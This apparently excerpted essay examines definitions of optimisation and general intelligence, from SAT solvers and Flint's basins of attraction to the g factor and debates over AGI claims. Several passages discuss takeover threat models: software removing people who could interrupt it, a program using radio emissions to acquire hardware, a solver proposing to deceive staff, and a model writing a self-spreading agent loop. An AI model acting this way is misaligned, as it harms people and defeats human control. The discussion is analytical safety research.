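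A SAT solver is therefore an optimiser that covers a very wide range of problems and is efficient on many of them. But it only returns a list of values or reports that it has found none.

### Who translates the problem

Before the solver started, the manager had to learn when Ben was free, decide that nobody should work twice in a day, and turn both into clauses. If the manager forgot that Cleo had already worked five nights in a row, the solver would still give her the sixth. Cook's translation is automatic, but it starts from a program that checks solutions. A person has to write that program, and nobody can write one for a task like summarising a letter.

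The solver's breadth therefore depends on the form in which it receives the tasks. It may solve most of a hundred planning problems written as formulas, but it solves none of them when they are written as emails from managers. Much of the generality comes from the person who can turn an unfamiliar situation into clauses and interpret the result.

A definition can partly answer the objection by requiring that tasks come in their ordinary form, because the solver alone would then score very low. But a language model can often translate a manager's email into clauses and pass them to a solver. Together, the two programs accept ordinary requests and still only return schedules, so even a broad definition with realistic tasks can include such a tool.

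### Solvers and steering systems

Skalse's explanation is that the word "optimizer" has two meanings. A solver returns an answer to a formally stated problem and does nothing else. A steering system acts on its surroundings to push them towards certain outcomes, as people do. (Skalse calls them optimizer_1 and optimizer_2.)

A system can be either of these without being the other. Linear programming can tell a bakery how many loaves and cakes to bake to earn the most from a limited supply of flour. If someone connected such a program's output to a video game's controls, there would be no reason to expect the game to move in any particular direction. Conversely, a simple learning program can keep a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. With practice it reliably steers the game towards high scores, but Skalse says that it runs no optimisation algorithm inside. Picking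 the best entry in a row is arguably a very small search, but a finished table with only one action for each situation wouldn't need it.

Skalse drew the distinction because some arguments about AI risk seem to switch from one meaning to the other. His main example is a passage in *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, about software that searches for solutions to problems its users set. Bostrom writes that if its methods are sophisticated enough, the software may plan its own search, and the plan might begin with acquiring more computers and eliminating people who could interrupt it. Skalse grants that powerful software might manage its own computation very well, but he sees no reason why this would lead it to act on the outside world.

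One reader of the post accepted that a solver is unlikely to turn itself into a steering system, but pointed out that its training procedure could turn it into one, so a system might be a solver early in training and a steering system later. Another reader imagined a program that picks whichever method it predicts will produce the answer soonest. The fastest method might be to run current through the computer in a pattern that emits radio waves, use these to reach a nearby router, and get money for better hardware. To prevent this, the same reader suggested rating methods by a fixed formula for the number of steps instead of by actual time.

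Skalse answered that this depends on how the system is designed. An optimisation algorithm inside a very intelligent system doesn't have to be intelligent itself or have access to the rest of the system's information about the world. His answer is convincing for a SAT solver, which represents only variables and clauses. It is less reassuring for a learning system, because training can change how the system works and its developers may not know what it represents.

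A more radical reply is that every solver is already a steering system. An algorithm is a mathematical description, but it runs on a physical machine that rearranges the matter around it. On this view, the boundary between the problem and the rest of the world exists only as long as engineers maintain it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) raises a related problem for traditional models of rational action, which treat an agent as cleanly separate from its environment even though a real agent is a physical part of it.

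Skalse had anticipated this reply. He compares a computer that solves large linear programs very quickly with one that solves them but also tries to stop people from turning it off. The two clearly differ, but not in power, because the harmless computer may be the better solver. Another commenter added that a system can change its surroundings without optimising them. A computer running a SAT solver warms the room, for instance, but does nothing to restore the temperature if someone opens a window. The critic is right that a solver could have dangerous side effects, and Skalse agrees that people should check for them case by case. That possibility is a reason to doubt that a particular machine is isolated, but solving a problem and optimising the surroundings are still different kinds of behaviour.

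### Selection and control

Abram Demski makes a similar distinction in *Selection vs Control* (2019), starting from Yudkowsky's account of optimisation power. A selection process can try any option, find out how good it is, and then try another, and only the final choice matters. A heat-seeking missile is instead a control process, because it flies only once and every turn affects where it can go next.

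Optimisation power is much easier to measure for selection. We can count all 512 settings of the shift schedule. For the missile, an observer has to decide which other flights were possible and what an unguided flight would have looked like, and observers may disagree.

A chess engine both searches and controls. It considers many moves in its model of the game, but it makes each move on the real board only once. Demski says that the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it. Such a search is limited by its model, so a robot may find an excellent path across its map and then walk into a chair that the map leaves out. Control also occurs inside a search. Checking each option uses computing time that can't be recovered, so a good search program has to choose carefully what to check next.

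Demski tries to define the distinction between selection and control exactly, but finds exceptions to each definition. The first is that in selection, an early choice never changes how good a later one will be. This is also true of playing a row of slot machines with fixed odds, which he counts as control because every pull costs money. The second is that a selection process matters only for its end result. This fits better, but natural selection has no end result, and he regards it as a clear case of selection. He finally suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system instead of two kinds of system.

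Natural selection also shows that Demski's distinction doesn't quite match Skalse's, although Demski thinks they were describing the same thing. It filters organisms without anyone having stated a formal problem, so it counts as selection in Demski's sense but not as a solver in Skalse's.

### Testing the definitions on the same cases

Daniel Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* restates a simple definition, under which a system optimises for a goal if the goal is met better than it would be if the system didn't exist or had its parts randomly scrambled. His earlier post, *Bottle Caps Aren’t Optimisers*, gives a counterexample. More water stays in a bottle with a cap than in one without, so the cap passes the test, but it is only a piece of plastic. Filan later realised that the definition can also exclude real optimisers. Suppose a second thermostat would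 take over if the first one failed. The room would be just as warm without the first thermostat, even though the first is controlling the heat.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) uses the bottle cap to argue for looking inside a system to decide whether it is an optimiser. In the passage that Demski quotes, a system is an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented within it. The cap doesn't qualify, because people did the optimising when they designed it. Demski objects that this definition excludes some powerful systems. A plant reaches complicated goals in a complicated environment without any apparent search. A guided missile may track its target with a simple model of the world and calculate its course from fixed formulas.

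Alex Flint takes the opposite approach in *The ground of optimization* (2020), defining optimisation by how a whole physical system behaves, regardless of how its parts work. The system includes whatever is being changed. It is an optimising system if it tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it.

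Newton's method for finding the square root of 2 fits this definition well. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly replaces it with the average of x and 2/x. From 1, the guesses are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142. If someone overwrites the last guess with 10, the next ones are 5.1, 2.75, 1.74, 1.44, 1.4145 and 1.4142. The program recovers from any positive number. A negative number is outside the basin and leads to −1.4142 instead. (Flint makes the same point with gradient descent, which moves a guess downhill on a curve.)

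A ball in a bowl also passes Flint's test, because it rolls back to the bottom after a push. The bottle cap fails because water that starts in the bottle merely stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a drop outside has no tendency to return. But the result depends partly on which states the observer includes in the basin. One critic imagined a sealed room and a cap that lets water molecules into the bottle but not out. The bottle gradually collects the water, so it counts as an optimising system if the basin includes every position in the room, but not if it includes only positions inside the bottle.

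Other readers found cases that the definition seems to exclude wrongly. A program can find the lowest point of some curves by solving an equation in one step, so there is no gradual movement to disturb. An extremely capable AI might aim only to keep a chess set in one position, and stop caring about it once something had disturbed it. Its target set would be as large as its basin, so the definition would exclude it for the same reason as the bottle cap.

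A proposal on the forum LessWrong defines an optimiser as a system that someone could easily redirect to other objectives. For each of a wide range of objectives, there must be a change that makes the system score unusually high, and the description of that change must be much shorter than a description of a new system built from scratch. A person counts as an optimiser because the same person with different values would pursue different ends. A toaster doesn't, because its parts barely help with anything but toasting.

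One reader commented that this definition is closer to that of a "general optimizer". A chess program full of hand-written chess rules would be hard to convert to draughts or backgammon, but it may be an excellent optimiser at chess. The proposal's author replied that someone could keep the program's planning algorithm and replace the rest. That works only if the planning algorithm is separate from the program's chess knowledge.

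The table applies the four definitions to seven cases.

| Case | Improves the outcome by being there | Searches internally | Moves robustly towards a target | Easy to redirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solver | yes | yes | some versions | yes |
| Newton's method | yes | arguably | yes | to other equations |
| Ball in a bowl | yes, thanks to the bowl | no | yes | no |
| Bottle cap | yes | no | no | no |
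| Thermostat | yes | no | yes, with its heater | to other temperatures |
| Chess engine | yes | yes | yes, on the board | depends on its design |
| Human | yes | yes, when planning | yes | yes |

The entry for robust movement in the SAT solver's row depends on the algorithm. Some solvers start with a value for every variable and change one variable at a time. If someone overwrites the values, these solvers continue from the new ones. Others keep a record of their guesses and deductions, and tampering with this record could make them return a wrong answer.

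*Defining optimization*, a page from the research group Dovetail, accepts that a ball in a bowl is an optimiser and says that the more interesting optimisers are the ones we call agents. It also says that optimising systems have no accepted formal definition. Dovetail's position avoids drawing an awkward boundary between optimisers and other systems, because Flint's examples form a continuous series. A barrier stops a ball rolling down, but a robot assigned to bring the ball to the bottom can lift it over, so the system with the robot withstands more kinds of disturbance.

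None of the four definitions excludes all the harmless tools while still including people and powerful machines. Requiring internal search excludes the thermostat but not the SAT solver. Requiring robust movement may exclude some solvers, but it still includes the ball. Requiring that a system be easy to redirect comes closest to requiring generality, but the SAT solver meets this requirement better than most chess engines, because anyone can give it a new objective by entering a new formula.

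### A formula for the whole world

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested in response to Skalse that the two kinds of optimiser differ in the information they have about their environment. He thought an extremely powerful SAT solver would look like a steering system if someone encoded the workings of the world as a formula and used the solver to find actions that would achieve a goal. Another reader asked whether this would still be true if the solver found the plan but didn't carry it out. Shah said that it then felt more like a solver, and that one which also acted would be both.

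A third participant argued that a SAT solver could be arbitrarily good at such formulas without acting on the world. If it tried every setting in turn on an enormous computer, it would run the same steps for a formula about the world as for one about shifts. This seems right about the solver's behaviour, but the answer to the formula about the world would be very different, because someone could use it as a plan.

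The shift schedule shows how this could go wrong. Suppose Cleo can't work nights either. With the nine original variables, the solver reports that no schedule exists. Now suppose the manager replaces the formula with one that covers the whole company and everything its computers can do. The shop could hire a fourth person or close at night, or someone could send Cleo a forged message saying that her job depends on working nights. If all three options satisfy the clauses, the solver may return any of them. The algorithm hasn't changed, but its possible answers now include some that would hurt people.

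*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), a forum essay written partly as a story, argues that the danger lies in powerful optimisation itself, because being very good at general tasks brings dangerous options within reach. In the discussion, one participant said that Newton's method is safe because it works in a restricted domain, but that in a broad domain even an innocent objective could be disastrous if a system pursued it far enough. One example was a baseball optimised for speed, which at the extreme would produce intense radiation.

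Another commenter objected that an extremely precise measurement is only a number on paper, although the means of getting it might be dangerous. The participant accepted that many targets are harmless, such as a dumpling that weighs exactly one kilogram, but still expected extreme results in a broad domain to be generally dangerous. A further argument was that human life depends on many conditions staying within narrow limits, such as the amount of oxygen in the air, and that pushing one quantity very hard is likely to push others outside them.

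This argument explains why the same solver is harmless with one formula and worrying with another. It is less convincing as a claim about most objectives. Speed can always increase, but a SAT formula leaves nothing to gain once all its clauses are true. The worst plans for the shop come from what the manager left out of the formula, such as a clause against deceiving the staff, and a solver could find one of these plans without pushing anything to an extreme.

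### What turns a tool into an agent

An agent here is a steering system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. A SAT solver given an ordinary formula lacks four things that a human agent has. It has no world model, which is a representation of how its surroundings work, and no access to actions that affect those surroundings. It also lacks persistence, because it stops when it has an answer and doesn't check what happens next. Finally, it has no standing goal, since a user supplies a new objective with each formula.

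| System | World model | Access to actions | Persistence | Standing goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solver with the shift formula | no | no | no | no |
| SAT solver with the company formula | yes, in the formula | no | no | no |
| Thermostat | no | one switch | yes | the set temperature |
| Chess engine | the game only | legal moves | for one game | winning |
| Human | broad | many | yes | many |

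The thermostat has an action, persistence and a goal, but it is harmless because it has no model of anything and can only turn the heating on and off. The solver with the company formula has a broad model, but its plan has no effect until someone carries it out. A system needs both a broad world model and broad access to actions before it can do much damage by itself. Persistence and a standing goal make the damage harder to stop, since a system with both can try something else when a person blocks its plan. *Agents are dangerous*, another Dovetail page, says that an agent built around general-purpose search can optimise anything its world model covers, and can also increase its own optimisation power.

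These four properties are independent of the solver's skill. But that also means that other people can add them without improving the solver at all. An engineer could write a short program that does the following:

1. Update the formula with the latest readings from cameras and other sensors.
2. Ask the solver for a plan that achieves a fixed goal.
3. Carry out the first action in the plan.
4. Go back to step 1.

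This loop makes the solver part of a steering system. The formula contains the world model, and the loop provides the persistence. Engineers already build machines in much the same way. Branwen notes that most robots couldn't operate without constantly solving enormous systems of equations. Most such robots are safe because their models and range of actions are narrow.

The story in *Optimality is the tiger* applies this reply to a language model. Its imaginary model only answers questions, and has no memory between answers, no wishes, and no training in long-term planning. The user asks for the best way to get many paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it returns a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code. The program is an agent with a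 stated goal. To write it, the model only had to recognise that such a program might work, and it needed no hidden aim. The essay stresses that the agent part doesn't have to be clever, because a few clumsy scripts are enough to keep prompting a clever model.

One critic of *Optimality is the tiger* said that it presents an intuition as an argument, and that agency and optimisation power can't be independent under any reasonable definition. The second objection has some force, because a system that can act, observe the results and try again will usually achieve more than one that gives a single answer. The essay's account of what would happen if the user ran the program is also speculation. In that account, the scripts improve themselves and spread across the local computers, and each step depends on generated code working without supervision.

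The more modest point doesn't depend on any of this. Someone who tests only a language model, or only a solver, learns how good its answers are but not what a larger system will do with them. The ARC-AGI-3 harnesses also give a language model memory and access to actions that it lacks by itself. In the story, the user reads the program, can't tell what it might do, and decides not to run it. If the user had already let the model run its own code, the program could have run without anyone making that decision.

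## Whether the definitions fit human general intelligence

Most definitions of AGI use people as their model of a general system. Whether people would meet a task-based definition depends on which tasks it includes. They do well if the tasks are ones humans do, but if the definition covers every task a computer could run, they fail nearly all of them.

### The argument that humans are specialists

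Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that human intelligence isn't general in any meaningful way. Their co-author Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former head of AI research at Meta, had already said on a podcast that human generality is "simply an illusion" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*).

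People call humans general for two reasons. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many things, such as making complex plans, moving around and understanding what they see. The other is that a human can specialise in almost anything, from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues think both reasons are circular, because people define generality by what humans do and then present humans as the best example of it.

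Whether a system counts as general depends on which tasks are on the list. If the tasks are catching mice, jumping onto walls and hearing faint rustling, a cat scores close to 1, a person does badly, and the cat counts as the general system. Definitions such as those of Hendrycks and colleagues and Morris and colleagues use human abilities as the standard, so humans can be expected to do well on them. A list of human tasks can still separate a broad machine from a narrow one, and using it doesn't require claiming that humans are general in any wider sense. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that the word "general" matters when it names the goal of a whole field, because a belief in human generality leads researchers to imitate people. That is a good reason to add non-human tasks to the list, but it isn't evidence about how broad human abilities are.

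Their main evidence is chess. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best player ever, has adapted to the game as well as any human has. Yet computers beat him easily, and Goldfeder and colleagues say writing a program that does so is no longer particularly difficult. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. On the podcast, LeCun explained that people don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

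This shows a limit on human capability, not on generality. A person could lose to a different specialist at each of a hundred tasks and still be broader than any of them. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman’s Law of Diminishing Returns*, notes that people sometimes call such an agent "second-best" at everything.

The chess example is less damaging because people can learn skills their ancestors didn't need to survive, and millions have learned to play chess far better than chance. Goldfeder and colleagues make the more cautious claim that people can't adapt to many such tasks "at a high level". The best machine sets that level, so it rises whenever a better program appears. A world champion in 1950 met the standard because there were no strong chess programs, but an equally good player today doesn't meet it.

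### General and universal intelligence

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied to LeCun on X in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder reports that Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the tasks it learns from. But he argued that the architecture of a general system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he called human brains and large AI models "approximate Turing Machines". He also found it remarkable that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

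Goldfeder and colleagues deny that they confused universal intelligence with general intelligence. They define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments, as in Legg and Hutter's measure. They say Hassabis seems to use "general intelligence" to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. They say that humans have neither. Even if brains are roughly Turing-complete, which they don't consider obvious, real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. They write that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

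Hassabis's argument from Turing machines doesn't establish that human intelligence is general. A laptop with unlimited memory could also run any program, but someone would have to write the program first. Turing-completeness guarantees only that a system can follow instructions for a task, which is much easier than learning an unfamiliar task from data. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran makes a related complaint in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He thinks much of the debate confuses human intelligence with Turing's idea of universal computation. Hassabis separates "general" from "universal", but then defends human generality by referring to everything computable, which is the universal task set.

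The argument from limited resources is correct, but it applies to every person, animal and machine. Consider a rule that gives a yes or no for every possible set of answers to 40 yes-or-no questions. There are 2^40 sets of answers, or about 1.1 trillion. Most such rules have no pattern, so storing one takes about 1.1 trillion bits, or 137 gigabytes. With 100 questions, a typical rule takes about 10^30 bits, far more than any brain or existing computer could hold. People, chimpanzees, calculators and the largest AI systems can therefore all learn only a negligible fraction of these rules. Because that fraction is near zero for all of them, it can't show which is more general. Counting rules this way also gives each one equal weight, and with that kind of weighting, all learners perform equally well on average under the no-free-lunch theorem.

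Blind spots are a more interesting problem, because people can list only the tasks that someone has thought of. A blind spot would be a pattern in the world that no human concept can capture. Reversing a secure hash and navigating by echoes don't qualify, since we know that we are bad at them. If there were many blind spots, we might expect animals to often succeed in ways that nobody could explain. Biologists have explained how bats use echoes, even though people are bad at navigating this way, which suggests that human understanding reaches well beyond human skill. This evidence is weak, however, because a pattern that nobody can grasp might look like noise.

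### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills and tasks.

They reach this definition by sorting existing ones in two ways. The first is whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. The second is whether the tasks are all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks humans can do, or only the important tasks humans can do. SAI requires a system to be able to learn important tasks, whether or not humans can do them.

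They also require that a definition be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. In their view, Legg and Hutter's definition isn't feasible, because no finite system can perform well in every computable environment. They consider definitions based on human breadth inconsistent because these definitions call something general that isn't. They consider the definition in OpenAI's charter impossible to assess because a tester would need an ever-growing list of jobs.

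Related tasks can share most of the energy they need, as when a calculator uses one procedure for infinitely many sums. The case against feasibility relies partly on the assumption that every task needs its own share, so that dividing a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each one. Legg and Hutter's measure can also rank systems that are all far from the maximum.

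Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised systems to outperform general ones in practice. They argue, for example, that a system that folds proteins should not also have to fold laundry. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, succeeded because it was designed and trained for that one problem. Training a network on several tasks can also make it worse at some of them, because the tasks compete for the same parts of the network. But Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a broad system might match a specialist if it divides itself into specialised parts. To its user, such a system would still be one machine that folds both proteins and laundry, so its internal specialisation would not make it less general when judged by its scores.

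Measuring speed doesn't remove the need to choose tasks. Suppose one system learns ten useful tasks in an hour each, while another learns nine of them in a minute each but never learns the tenth. Which one adapts faster depends on how important the tenth task is. The definition of "utility" determines which tasks count, and therefore which system ranks first, but Goldfeder and colleagues leave it undefined. They mention economic value and social agreement as possibilities, and say that the choice is largely separate from their argument.

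They consider Chollet's definition the closest to SAI, but they object to his word "general" and to his use of humans as the benchmark. Unlike his formula, their measure does not account for what a system knew beforehand. Their definition still uses humans as a standard, since an SAI must be able to surpass humans at everything humans can do.

### What the g factor measures

Psychologists use "general intelligence" differently, to mean a single factor, g, which Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. This pattern is now called the positive manifold. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that one factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores across a set of tests.

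In Spearman's data, students' marks in French and English had a correlation of 0.67. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance the two have in common, 0.67 × 0.67 ≈ 0.45, so English marks account for about 45 per cent of the variance in French marks. French had a correlation of 0.88 with a combined factor calculated from all the subjects, so that factor accounts for about 77 per cent. If the factor were the only thing the two subjects had in common, the correlation between them would be the product of their correlations with it, and English would need a correlation of 0.67 / 0.88 ≈ 0.76 with the factor.

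These correlations are among the most reliable results in psychology. Krakauer notes that different sets of tests give factors that correlate above 0.95 with each other, and that g predicts success in education and at work. The cause of g is much less certain. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities. Suppose French and English each depend on 100 independent, equally important abilities and share 67 of them. The correlation between them is then 67/100 = 0.67, even though no single general ability exists.

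Whatever its cause, g describes differences between people. It doesn't measure how many things one person can do. Three calculators with different batteries show why:

| Battery | Sums per minute | Products per minute | Square roots per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Medium | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Strong | 60 | 30 | 15 |

Suppose a group of calculators takes several tests, and the scores on every pair of tests have a correlation of 1. One factor then explains all the variation, even though each calculator can do only arithmetic. In a town of identical people who can all cook, keep accounts, play the violin and draft contracts, scores would not vary, so there would be no correlations and no general factor (g), even though each person has a broad range of abilities. For the same reason, g does not measure abilities that all humans have and other animals lack.

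The size of the factor also depends on who takes the tests and which tests they take. Hernández-Orallo reports that Spearman found an average correlation of 0.78 in a group with low ability and 0.47 in a group with normal ability. One explanation is that the tests were too easy for the second group. When researchers in a later experiment gave more able people harder problems, the more able group had higher correlations than the less able group.

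### A general factor in language models

Krakauer looked for a similar factor in AI by treating language models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. He collected published results on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, although 58 per cent of the possible scores were missing. Among the eight benchmarks with enough overlap, all 28 pairs had positive correlations, with an average of 0.82.

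He then calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation. He calls this component G. His main analysis used the 19 models with results on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science.

| Models | Number | Variation explained by G |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 19 | 90% |
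| All models, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

The first figure is high partly because newer models tend to be better at everything, which produces positive correlations even between unrelated skills. Krakauer therefore estimated how scores rose with release date and analysed how far each model was above or below that trend. In this analysis, g still explained 77 per cent of the variance.

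To check whether each factor could have appeared by chance, he also shuffled every benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times and kept a factor only if it was larger than in at least 95 per cent of the shuffled data sets. G passed in all seven analyses, and no second factor passed in any. For the newest models, G's share on four benchmarks fell to 64 per cent, and there seemed to be a second factor that separated long reasoning from recall. Only four models had the necessary results, so he couldn't test this and treats it as a description.

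Krakauer attributes the fall from 92 to 77 per cent to companies making different kinds of models after all following the same recipe. This is plausible, but each percentage comes from only seven models. His shuffling test shows that both groups have a G but does not show that the two values differ. A separate test did find a change in early 2024, though he cautions that it used overlapping sets of models and can show a break when the trend is gradual. Part of the fall may also come from the benchmarks. As models approach full marks, their scores vary less, which can weaken correlations. Spearman's tests may have been too easy for his more able group, with the same effect.

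He also subtracted G from the scores and examined what was left. Seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks then had negative correlations, and the average across all ten was −0.24. He takes this as evidence of hidden trade-offs, for example between knowledge and coding. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to G, so for any one model the five remainders add up to nearly zero. If they vary by similar amounts, their average correlation has to be about −1/4, whether or not the models have trade-offs. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated at 0.59 with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic at 0.53 with coding.

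Other researchers have also found a strong common factor. In the 2024 study that Krakauer uses for comparison, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found that one factor explained about 66 per cent of the variation. They preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge and they found little sign of the ability to reason about new problems. The sixteen systems studied by Shi and colleagues also varied mostly along one dimension. Hernández-Orallo had earlier examined whether the factor weakens among more able systems, using programs from a 2015 video game competition and simple agents in simulated worlds. He found no weakening in either group.

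Krakauer argues that a claim about approaching AGI should be a claim that one factor is coming to dominate these correlations. His own results show why this is a poor measure of breadth. From the earlier group of seven models to the later one, average performance on the five benchmarks rose from 59 to 80 per cent, while G's share fell. On average, the later models could do more of every kind of task, but they differed more in what they did best.

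### Humans and chimpanzees

We learn more about the breadth of human ability by comparing humans with other species than by comparing people with each other. Human brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, and the two species share most of their DNA. Yet people learn to sail ships, forge steel, prove theorems and land probes on Mars. Evolution can't have prepared us for each of these tasks separately, so whatever changed in our ancestors must have helped with many kinds of problem.

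Fighting with a spear and working at a forge may look more different than they are. Both require a person to plan in stages and correct their movements as they go, so an improvement in planning or motor control could help with both.

The charge of circularity applies here too, because humans chose this list of achievements. A chimpanzee would beat most people at climbing trees, for example. We can partly avoid the problem by taking the tasks from other animals. People have matched beavers by building dams, birds by building aircraft and bats by building sonar, but these animals have not learned each other's skills. This suggests that humans can learn in an unusually wide range of domains. It doesn't show that this ability has a single source, since language, larger brains and the patience to practise may all contribute.

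### Breadth through culture and teaching

Humans had much the same brains in the Stone Age, but they couldn't do most of the tasks on a modern list. A person from 30,000 years ago would get no points in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme for reading and writing, and very few for mathematics. Much of the breadth of human ability may therefore come from learning solutions that other people found.

In Scientific American, the cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan points out that children now learn basic programming and teenagers pass calculus, which would have been impossible for people a few hundred years ago. He doesn't think this makes them more intelligent than their ancestors. He attributes the change to humanity having gathered more knowledge and teaching different things, less about growing food and more about computation. Lupyan also disputes the usual interpretation of g and regards intelligence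 tests as snapshots of current cultural values and conditions.

Learning from other people explains why human abilities have expanded so quickly without much change in the brain, but it doesn't explain the gap with chimpanzees. A chimpanzee given the same lessons as a human would not learn calculus. Being able to learn almost any subject from teachers is itself a broad ability, and someone had to invent calculus before anyone could teach it. The explanation matters most for predicting how a learner will do on problems no one has solved, because a student who masters ten established subjects may make no progress on them.

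Tool use also complicates the choice of test conditions. Krakauer compares testing a language model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. He argues that intelligence belongs to the person and their tools together. On that view, the chess example changes too, because people with computers play chess extremely well. But if testers count every tool as part of the person, they can't tell what the person contributes.

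### Trade-offs and weaker general systems

The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that different problems require different abilities, and some abilities conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly because their minds are changing so fast, but this also makes them poor long-term planners. She expects machines to face similar limits.

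If she is right, no mind can be the best possible learner and the best possible planner at the same time. That would rule out a perfect score on every task, but minds could still differ in breadth, because an adult can still learn and plan well enough to run a farm or study law. Her argument works best against the view that general intelligence is one quantity that improves everything as it grows.

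A system could also be general while performing below human level. People are specialised for walking, throwing and reading each other's intentions, which is one reason they find walking easier than calculus. A machine without these specialisations might learn as wide a range of subjects as a person but do worse at nearly all of them. It would fail almost every test with a pass mark set at human ability, even if it could learn subjects its designers had never considered. The Emerging AGI category in *Levels of AGI* could include such a system, but definitions that treat "general" and "human-level" as synonyms exclude it.

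### Claims that machines already qualify

In February 2026, four academics claimed in *Nature* that existing language models have general intelligence. Their article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), starts from a common informal definition, under which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can.

Johnson, writing for the University of California, summarises their case. They look for breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth, meaning strong performance within each. They don't require perfection, mastery of everything, a humanlike design or superhuman ability, since no individual person has to meet such standards. They then consider three levels of evidence:

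1. **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
2. **Expert level:** gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning.
3. **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few humans make.

They say leading models meet the first two. For the first, Johnson mentions a study from the same university in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of Turing tests.

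Hassabis uses nearly the same definition but reaches the opposite conclusion. He has described AGI as able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", and in January 2026 he said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). Part of the disagreement may come from the difference between "a human" and "humans". Chen and colleagues compare models with individual people, which is a much lower standard than comparing them with humanity as a whole. Humanity can practise surgery, translate Korean poetry and design aircraft engines, but no single person can do all three.

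The definition also depends on which tasks count as cognitive. In the comments on Daily Nous, Daniel Story objects that Chen and his co-authors define general intelligence by human tasks but call it a human-centred bias when critics require a body. They answer these critics with the examples of Stephen Hawking, whose physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence, and an imaginary alien that communicates only by radio. These examples make it plausible that a mind can be intelligent without moving. But controlling a body may still be one of the cognitive tasks that humans do, and a definition based on human tasks needs a reason to leave it out. Goldfeder and colleagues use the coffee test to make a similar point against the article.

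Other critics deny that good performance is enough. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues on Daily Nous that a large enough look-up table could pass any typed test, which is also Block's objection. He adds that we infer intelligence from a person's answers partly because we know a human brain produced them. A shopper can recognise real fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that someone has been making imitations. This is a sound point about evidence, but he assumes that intelligence is something underlying the performance. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the claim in Nature to the opposite assumption, functionalism, which identifies a mind by what it does.

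People also disagree about whether the way a model learns bears on its intelligence. Chen and his co-authors say that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who took a year. They are right about chess skill, but the comparison doesn't answer people who regard efficient learning as part of intelligence. Elisa Freschi, another commenter on Daily Nous, notes that children learn a language from far less material than language models need. LeCun has since gone further, suggesting, according to The Decoder, that current language models aren't intelligent because a system shows intelligence by solving new problems without prior training.

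*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, objects that the Nature article moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same. The post treats intelligence as many related abilities, so the answer to the question in the article's title could be yes in one sense and no in another. In a passage that Easwaran quotes, Chen and his co-authors say it is coherent to hold that even humans lack general intelligence, but they set that view aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. They therefore argue for a conditional conclusion, that if an individual human counts as generally intelligent, so does a leading language model.

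Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims rest on mistaking high benchmark scores for flexibility in the real world. Tests with unfamiliar tasks can provide some evidence. The very low scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games a month after the Nature article supported the critics. GPT-6 Astra's results in September give them much less support, although the games are far simpler than most real work.
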